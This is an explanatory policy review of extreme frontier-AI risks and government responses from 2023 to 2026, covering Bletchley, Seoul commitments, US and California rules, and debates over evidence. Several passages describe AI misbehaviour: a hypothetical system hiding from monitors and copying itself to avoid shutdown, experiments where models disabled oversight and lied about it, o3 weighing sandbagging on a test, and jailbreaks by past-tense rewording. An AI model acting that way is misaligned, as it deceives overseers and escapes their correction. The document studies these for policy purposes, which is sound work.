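# Extreme risks from frontier AI: what governments know, what experts agree on, and what has been done, 2023 to 2026

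## What extreme risk, evidence and agreement mean in AI policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems people build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to explaining a laboratory procedure, because its developer has trained it on very large and varied data. This breadth makes the models valuable, but it also worries governments, because developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and some of its abilities may help people cause harm on a very large scale. Extreme risk usually means the possibility of mass death, very large economic loss, or lasting loss of human control.

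The policymakers who have to deal with extreme AI risk are legislators, ministers, officials and government scientists. The scientists include staff at two public testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. Academics and company researchers supply much of the evidence and often advise governments, but their agreement does not count as a state's agreement.

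What counts as "frontier" keeps changing, which makes the term hard to define in law. California and the European Union both use the amount of computation that went into training a model. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code doubted that this threshold would last. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross it within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written for governments, notes that developers now also improve models by letting them compute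 for longer while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

### How mass harm could come about

Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In the biological case, someone who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training asks a model for help. The model gathers scattered published information, explains what the person does not understand and suggests why an experiment failed. This help takes the person further than a search engine would have, and they produce a working pathogen and release it. The chemical case is the same, but with a toxic agent.

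Most of the argument about this risk is about uplift, which is what the model adds over other resources. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But a person using such a model still needs equipment, regulated materials and hands-on skill, and some experts think these obstacles would stop most novices. Others worry more about trained people, who would work faster with the model's help.

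A large cyberattack could begin with an attacker giving a target to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to plan and act towards a goal with little human input. The agent would survey the target's network, find a flaw in its software, write code to exploit the flaw, maintain access, and steal or destroy data. The need for skilled workers has always limited how many such operations a group can run at once, and full automation would remove that limit. If the targets include power grids or payment systems, the damage would spread well beyond the first victim. Defenders can run the same search and repair the flaw first, so more capable AI does not by itself favour attackers or defenders.

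Loss of control means that people can no longer dependably steer, restrict or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It can happen without anyone acting maliciously. The common explanation starts with misalignment, where a system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

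Suppose that a far more capable system has picked up a wrong goal in a similar way, and that a company gives it access to cloud servers and permission to run code. Correction or shutdown would interfere with the goal, so the system hides its activity from monitors and copies itself elsewhere. By the time its operators learn of the problem, they can no longer stop it. This can happen only if the system has the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Researchers have seen parts of this scenario in experiments, where models told to reach a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. Experts dispute whether such behaviors could ever combine into something humans cannot reverse.

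Definitions of loss of control also differ. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control. An AI agent that escaped its supervisors' control for a weekend would arguably meet the first definition but not the second, so two officials could disagree about whether the same event was a loss of control.

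### How bad is "catastrophic"?

"Extreme risk" has no fixed meaning. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk", while the EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a five-point scale of severity.

| Source and term | People | Money | Other conditions |
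|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass harm, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
| EU AI Act: "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | A link to the most advanced capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the potential to spread at scale |
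| Saeri and colleagues: "catastrophic" harm | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion lost | One kind of harm is enough, and damage to democracy or privacy on a civilisational scale also qualifies; experts judged the next five years |

The human threshold in the MIT-led study is 20,000 times California's, while the financial one is only 100 times higher. An attack that killed 5,000 people would far exceed California's threshold but would not reach the study's top severity level on deaths alone. California's two thresholds work out at $20 million per casualty and the study's at $100,000 per death, so the study's financial threshold is much easier to reach than its human one. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that some experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. Their panel's probability of catastrophe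 therefore cannot be read as a probability of mass death, and it is of little use to a Californian official assessing the risk that SB 53 describes.

The numbers also don't rest on any theory of where catastrophe begins. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, twice the final figure, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law's exclusions may matter more than the figure. SB 53 excludes harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, which in effect makes uplift part of the legal test. The European definition does something similar by requiring that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

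### What officials can learn from each kind of evidence

Most of what anyone knows about a model before its release comes from ability tests. Testers give the model a fixed list of questions or tasks, such as finding flaws in a piece of software, and often compare its score with that of human specialists. Pre-deployment testing combines these tests with attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. A high score is decent evidence that the model can do the task under test conditions, but weaker evidence of how it will perform outside them. In 2025 one AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. In another case that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. The models then made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more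 often, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

An uplift trial comes closer to answering the question a minister would ask. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task, and compare the results. They can't ask participants to make real weapons, so weapons trials use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and someone then has to argue that success with the substitute carries over to the real task. The early trials were small, and their participants may not have resembled real attackers. These trials found either no effect or effects small enough to be due to chance, but a later trial by a developer found that AI helped substantially with substitute tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. When a small trial finds no effect, a moderate effect is still quite possible. Trials also become outdated quickly,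 since developers may release a stronger model before the results appear.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or automated systems look for ways past a model's safeguards, as an attacker would. One success proves that a weakness exists. Researchers have got past some safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that the safeguards are sound, because the outcome depends on who was on the team, how many attempts they had and what access the developer allowed them.

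Real incidents carry great weight with legislators because they show that a danger is not confined to laboratories. But they are poor evidence of how much difference AI made. Attacks may become more frequent because criminals have AI, or they may only seem to because detection has improved, and Bengio and colleagues say that the reports rarely allow confident attribution. Small incidents can also reveal how a catastrophe might happen, but there can be no direct record of one until it occurs.

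Forecasts are the remaining kind of evidence. Expert elicitation produces them by asking specialists for probabilities or ratings under a fixed procedure. A Delphi study does this in rounds. The experts answer anonymously and give reasons, read what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. The rounds are meant to remove disagreement that comes from misread definitions and to reduce the influence of well-known experts, while leaving real disagreement visible. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. They say that the resulting probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the wording of the scale could push a given risk above or below 10%. A forecast of this kind is good evidence of what informed people think, but it does not establish that they are right, and for events without precedent there is little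 to check it against.

### Why a test may mislead

The European Code sets a standard for tests of the most advanced models. A test needs internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. It also needs external validity, meaning that the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the result. These are ordinary scientific requirements, but AI models make them hard to meet in unusual ways.

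The oldest problem with testing models is memorisation. If the training data included the questions or close copies of them, a model may score well by recalling the answers, which overstates its ability. Tests can also understate ability. Outside testers have sometimes found stronger hacking abilities than the first tests did by giving the model better supporting software.

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of o3 during a test of dangerous knowledge in which a high score might lead to the removal of that knowledge. The reasoning includes the possibility that the exercise may be a test, and then the option of deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging, in order to be deployed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that leading systems are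 getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Low scores on dangerous tasks, on which any verdict of "safe enough" depends, are therefore weaker evidence than they were, although a high score still shows that the model can do the task.

Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders mostly know what developers choose to tell them. Withholding some of this information is defensible, since a full account of a biological test might help someone who wants to cause harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. An official reading a reassuring summary therefore has to judge both the quality of the test and what the developer chose to disclose.

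### The evidence dilemma

These limits, combined with the speed of development, create what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers can act on weak evidence and risk rules that are useless or harmful and hard to undo, or wait for strong evidence and risk getting it too late. The United Nations panel puts more stress on the second danger, that the moment for decision may have passed by the time the evidence exists. This slight difference in emphasis matters because the dilemma itself does not favour either course. Its severity depends on how long good evidence takes to gather, how quickly harm could follow a new ability, and how easily a government could repeal a mistaken rule.

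One way to ease the dilemma is to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which abilities trigger which safeguards. The trigger is called a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are meant to apply. Under a typical rule, the developer will tighten security and restrict access if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. This only works if someone can tell when a model has reached the threshold. In 2025 several developers could not tell, and applied the stronger safeguards because they could not rule the danger out. That choice put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. If they had required proof of danger first, the same test results would not have triggered the stronger safeguards.

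### Four questions on which people may agree

Reports that experts or governments "agree about AI risk" usually combine four separate questions: whether the harm is possible, how it would come about, how likely it is (over what period and at what threshold), and what to do about it.

Agreement on one of these carries over to the next much less often than one might expect. Two officials may both accept that loss of control is possible, while one puts the probability at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand. Two who agree on the probability may still disagree about remedies, because one expects regulation to work and the other expects it to entrench large companies or give a rival state an advantage. The choice of remedy also depends on how the harm would come about. Someone who fears misuse will want checks on who can use a model, but those checks do little about a misaligned system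 that its own developer is running. People who disagree about nearly everything else sometimes support the same modest measure, such as compulsory incident reporting, because the sceptic wants evidence that the danger is small and the worried person wants early warning.

The scientific panels deliberately keep the fourth question separate. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised Bengio and colleagues, whose review endorses no particular policy. The UN panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, and its members serve in a personal capacity and do not each endorse every point. Having a nominee on either panel does not mean that a country has accepted a particular probability or remedy.

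## 2023 and 2024: governments acknowledge the risk and rely on voluntary commitments

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and 28 countries had agreed by early November that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm. They were much slower to decide what to do about it. For two years, governments relied mostly on promises from the companies that build the models. Few of the measures from that period are in force today. President Trump rescinded the main US executive order in January 2025, and California's first bill on the subject never became law.

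### From GPT-4 to a warning about extinction

GPT-4 by itself only answered requests, but people quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2024). Demonstrations like these do not measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it.

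On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists in the world, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US House of Representatives, is also on the list of names published with the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*.

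The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such fears and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared them. One sentence was enough for that, but it included no probability, date or mechanism, and no remedy beyond the word "priority". Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it honestly, since even that chance would justify a great deal of effort. The company heads could sign it without promising to slow development. Still, it was news to politicians in 2023 that so many serious people were worried.

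### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government published a paper on the risks of frontier AI in October 2023, and on 1 and 2 November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

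The governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They mentioned misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also conceded that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the risks hard to predict. They did not define "catastrophic" or say how likely such harm was. The British government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described a shared consensus on opportunities and risks, which for extreme risk meant agreement that the harm was possible.

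The declaration imposed no specific obligations, deadlines or penalties, and created no new body to check compliance. The countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" through existing international forums. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous abilities. They also recognised that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording that both supporters and opponents of new rules could cite, and agreed that national policies might differ with circumstances.

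Still, two rival powers had signed the same description of the danger, and the summit started some practical work. British ministers told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

### The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. It went further than the declaration in one respect, by requiring companies to give the government certain information.

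The order covered "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against their use.

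The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing such a model or intended to. The company had to describe its training plans, who owned and held the finished model's weights (its parameters), how it protected the training process and the weights from theft, and the results of its red-teaming. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the company only had to report results from tests it had run, so a company that had tested less had less to report. The tests covered by this interim rule were those on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

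Officials could not easily tell in advance which models would have dangerous abilities, so the order relied on how much computation was used to train them. Until the Commerce Department chose a better measure, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold in just under 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Real training runs are less efficient and take longer.

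The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It allowed Biden to impose the duty without waiting for Congress. Critics at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected to using a defence law in an order that was also motivated by worries about algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, though the reporting duty itself stayed fairly close to security. Because the duty rested on a presidential order, a later president could withdraw it, and it lasted less than fifteen months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates its repeal to 20 January 2025.

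The reporting rules did not let the government stop a company from releasing a model. If a company had reported that its new model was excellent at designing pathogens, it would have met its duty under the rules.

### What the first safety institutes could ask for

Governments also wanted to test models themselves. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries and the European Union discussed this in a smaller session with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China had signed the declaration the day before but did not take part in this session. The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, at the summit. Its first goal was to have its tests ready in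 time for the models companies would release in 2024.

The United States set up a counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, its standards agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

Both institutes got access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. They could not require a developer to hand over a model, give them more time with it or show them the training data, and they could not hold back a release that worried their own staff. Relying on the companies' continued cooperation also gave them some reason to avoid embarrassing those companies. But voluntary access was quick to arrange. A British or American statute might have taken years, and government scientists would have learned little in the meantime about how to test these systems.

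Funding was another limit, at least in the United States. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* put the US institute's annual budget at $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, since the FDA oversees thousands of products and the institute was looking at a handful of models. Still, $10 million was a tenth of what it might cost to train one of the models California was then proposing to regulate.

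### The promises made at Seoul

The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the opening day, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed a set of promises about severe risks. Four more companies joined later.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk from one of the company's models, without adequate safeguards, would become intolerable. It would also explain how the company had chosen those thresholds and give specific examples. The company would monitor how close its models came to the thresholds and set out beforehand how it would keep the risk below them. If no safeguard could do that, the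 company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Taken literally, this was a promise to give up a product, which is a major concession for a company. However, each company chose its own thresholds, took advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and could change its approach if it published its reasons. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they gave nobody the authority to rule that one of their models had done so.

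The companies also differed in what worried them. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere welcomed a growing focus on misinformation, data security and bias, and wanted to prioritise the risks most likely to cause problems. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

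At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the ministers' examples, which include a model that helps someone acquire a biological weapon and one that evades human oversight by copying itself. Shared thresholds would have dealt with the main weakness of the company promises, but at Seoul they were only a goal, and governments planned to develop proposals before the French summit.

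### How well the companies kept them

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tracked what the signatories published. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the following status for March 2025, about a month after the deadline.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) |
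| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original 16 signatories had done what they promised, if xAI's draft counts. Eight months later the total had not changed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a frontier safety policy.

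I would be wrong to call this a plain failure.

 

When METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2024, only three developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had detailed policies of the kind the Seoul text describes. Less than a year after the summit, twelve developers had them. Some of these companies might have written one anyway, but a public deadline probably helped.

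*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the test doesn't fully explain the low scores. Scores were among the weakest for defining how much risk a company would tolerate, which was central to the Seoul commitments, and no company reached 25% on it. Many companies also kept their discretion over major decisions, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider".

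These scores need careful interpretation, because a company could score badly and still have kept its Seoul commitments. The researchers scored only written commitments, so a company gets no credit for doing more than it has written down. They also wanted risk tolerance expressed as a probability and a severity, which the Seoul text never required. In addition, the researchers work for SaferAI, a safety organisation, and one of them helped devise the scheme behind the criteria.

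Anthropic's experience is more informative because it took thresholds more seriously than most companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that under the old policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and treats many of its safety plans as public goals that it will grade itself on rather than as hard commitments (Anthropic, 2026).

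Anthropic made the revision partly for political reasons. It had expected more action from governments and thought some of the strictest safeguards were impossible for one firm to achieve. It also found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. In biology, neither quick tests nor a longer laboratory trial settled whether its models were dangerous. The Seoul text allowed such a revision if the company explained it, which Anthropic did.

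### Twenty-five scientists ask for binding rules

The day before the Seoul summit opened, the journal *Science* published the paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others. They came from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere, and included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died that spring. They thought the voluntary measures were a useful start but fell far short of what was needed.

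Bengio and colleagues began their case with the speed of AI progress. Every year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates implied a roughly tenfold annual increase in effective computation. Companies also had enough cash to train models on a much larger scale. The researchers concluded that governments had to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next. Only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

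They asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to establish well-funded expert regulators, make incident reporting compulsory, protect whistleblowers and keep a register of frontier systems. They also wanted outside auditors to have access to a model's internal workings from the start of development, which was far more than either safety institute could demand. They said governments should be ready to require licences for exceptionally capable future systems and to halt their development.

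Two further ideas were meant to make this acceptable to people who disagreed about how fast AI would progress. First, strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed, so a sceptic who expected slow progress would also expect few burdens. Second, developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. A safety case for a weak model would be easy to make, because the model could not do much.

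A safety case requires evidence that may not exist. The 25 scientists acknowledged in their paper that tests for dangerous abilities were "limited to spot-checks and attempted demonstrations in specific settings" and could not reliably rule a danger out. They saw this as a reason to put the burden of proof on developers and to leave large safety margins. Someone worried about overregulation could draw the opposite conclusion, because if no test can establish safety, a duty to establish it may become a ban under a strict regulator or a paperwork exercise under a lenient one.

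In 2024, the case that AI posed extreme risks rested partly on measurement and partly on inference. Researchers had used data to estimate trends in spending and efficiency, and to assess AI's performance in narrow fields such as strategy games and predicting the shape of proteins. Experiments had also shown that systems sometimes satisfy the letter of their instructions but miss the purpose, and harms such as discrimination by algorithms were already documented. But no one had observed an AI system escape human control and resist correction in the real world, and Bengio and colleagues described some of the failures they feared as known only from theory or the laboratory. They also acknowledged a lack of consensus on how extreme risks would arise and how to manage them. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had collected probabilities, but these were opinions, not measurements. These limits don't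 make the argument bad, since policymakers plan for wars and pandemics on similar grounds, but in 2024 no one could prove that the danger was real or that it was imaginary.

### California's SB 1047

California came closest to turning these ideas into law. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature at the end of August 2024. The bill (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. A state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027.

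The aim was to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information available elsewhere, as the later SB 53 did.

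Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records of its tests that would let others repeat them. It could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It would also have had to protect whistleblowers, report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, have an independent audit every year.

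The Attorney General could have sued for damages or a court order. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The bill had become milder on its way through the legislature. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, used a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in a model. Given the state of testing, few developers of a powerful model could have been confident of that. The final bill required reasonable care, a standard from negligence law under which a company that took sensible precautions would have a defence even if something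 went wrong.

Supporters wanted these precautions to be enforceable. The Seoul promises were four months old, Congress had passed nothing comparable, and 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so a state law would reach most of the industry. Opponents objected partly because of this reach. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the bill would have set a de facto national standard, and technology companies lobbied intensely against it as a threat to innovation. Developers who publish their models' weights had a particular reason for concern, because the bill would have required them to consider what others might do with modified copies that they could not monitor or recall. The shutdown duty, however, would have applied only to copies under their own control.

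Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He added that a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of computing thresholds, and Biden's order had partly addressed it by setting a lower threshold for biological models. But it supports covering more models, or choosing them differently, more clearly than it supports covering none. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions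 of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Judging risk by how a system is used works well for a model that screens job applicants, but less well for weapons, where the dangerous user may be someone typing questions into an ordinary chatbot at home.

Finally, Newsom objected that he could not accept a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he said the US AI Safety Institute and his own administration were the right places to do that work. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three groups that had campaigned for the bill called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. They had some reason to find this last objection frustrating, because the institute could test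 only what companies agreed to show it, while the bill would have required developers to test their largest models, record the results in enough detail for the tests to be repeated, and let auditors see them.

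## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over how much evidence should come before regulation

Newsom's last objection to SB 1047, that it lacked an empirical basis, was common. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects other examples. Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress had told Newsom in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to rely on existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of earlier technology.

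Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that evidence matters, but they disagree about who should have to supply it and what a government may do before it is available.

### Laws that produce evidence

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise California on governing AI, and their working group reported in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill, but recommended policies that would generate the missing evidence. Developers would disclose more about their safety practices and pre-release tests. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, and a new system would collect reports of harms that occurred once models were in use. Outside researchers would get a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will sue or ban them for testing a model in good faith. They need one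 because testing a safeguard means trying to break it, which usually violates the developer's terms of service.

Regulators and legislators would use this information in later decisions. If incident reports showed that criminals were using a model to attack hospitals, for instance, a regulator might already have the power to respond. If not, legislators would at least know there was a gap in the law.

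Bommasani and colleagues also took a much broader view of evidence than Lofgren's letter suggests. Officials often want randomised trials in medicine, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that, so the working group also counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

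The historical examples chosen favour early action. Researchers had identified weaknesses in the internet's security well before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program infected 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day. By the time the network became commercial, its insecure design was very hard to change. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies supported research organisations that would call for more studies. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain.

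In all these cases, however, the warnings turned out to be right. A fair sample would include false alarms. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists, describe one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government once restricted encryption software because it would help criminals communicate in secret. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

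The working group found that evidence of weapons risks and of problems with control had grown between its draft in March 2025 and its final text in June. In April, for example, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed that September, was one outcome of the group's work.

Disclosure works best when small harms come before large ones, because there is then something to report and time to respond. It offers less protection against a catastrophe that comes without such warnings. The working group knew this and wrote that the costs of inaction are "extremely high" if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, though it was uncertain whether they are.

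### Who holds the evidence

Casper and colleagues think a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the companies that would have to obey a rule control much of the evidence for it. Their example is Bing Chat, an AI assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind it, so other researchers could not learn from them. American lawyers also advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in documents that an opponent could later use in court.

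Even honest researchers produce skewed evidence, because some harms are easier to measure than others and there is no data on harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of this record.

Casper and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels governs how the company sells its food. Limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help produce that understanding.

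SB 1047 contained both substantive and process rules. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have required developers to keep test records, report incidents and undergo audits. On this view, a lack of evidence might have justified removing the ban, but it was a poor reason to veto the reporting duties too.

Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures for gathering evidence on AI risks and checked how far seven jurisdictions had adopted them by February 2025. The European Union had adopted nine fully and five partly. Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a public AI safety institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, a measure intended to make companies compete on safety.

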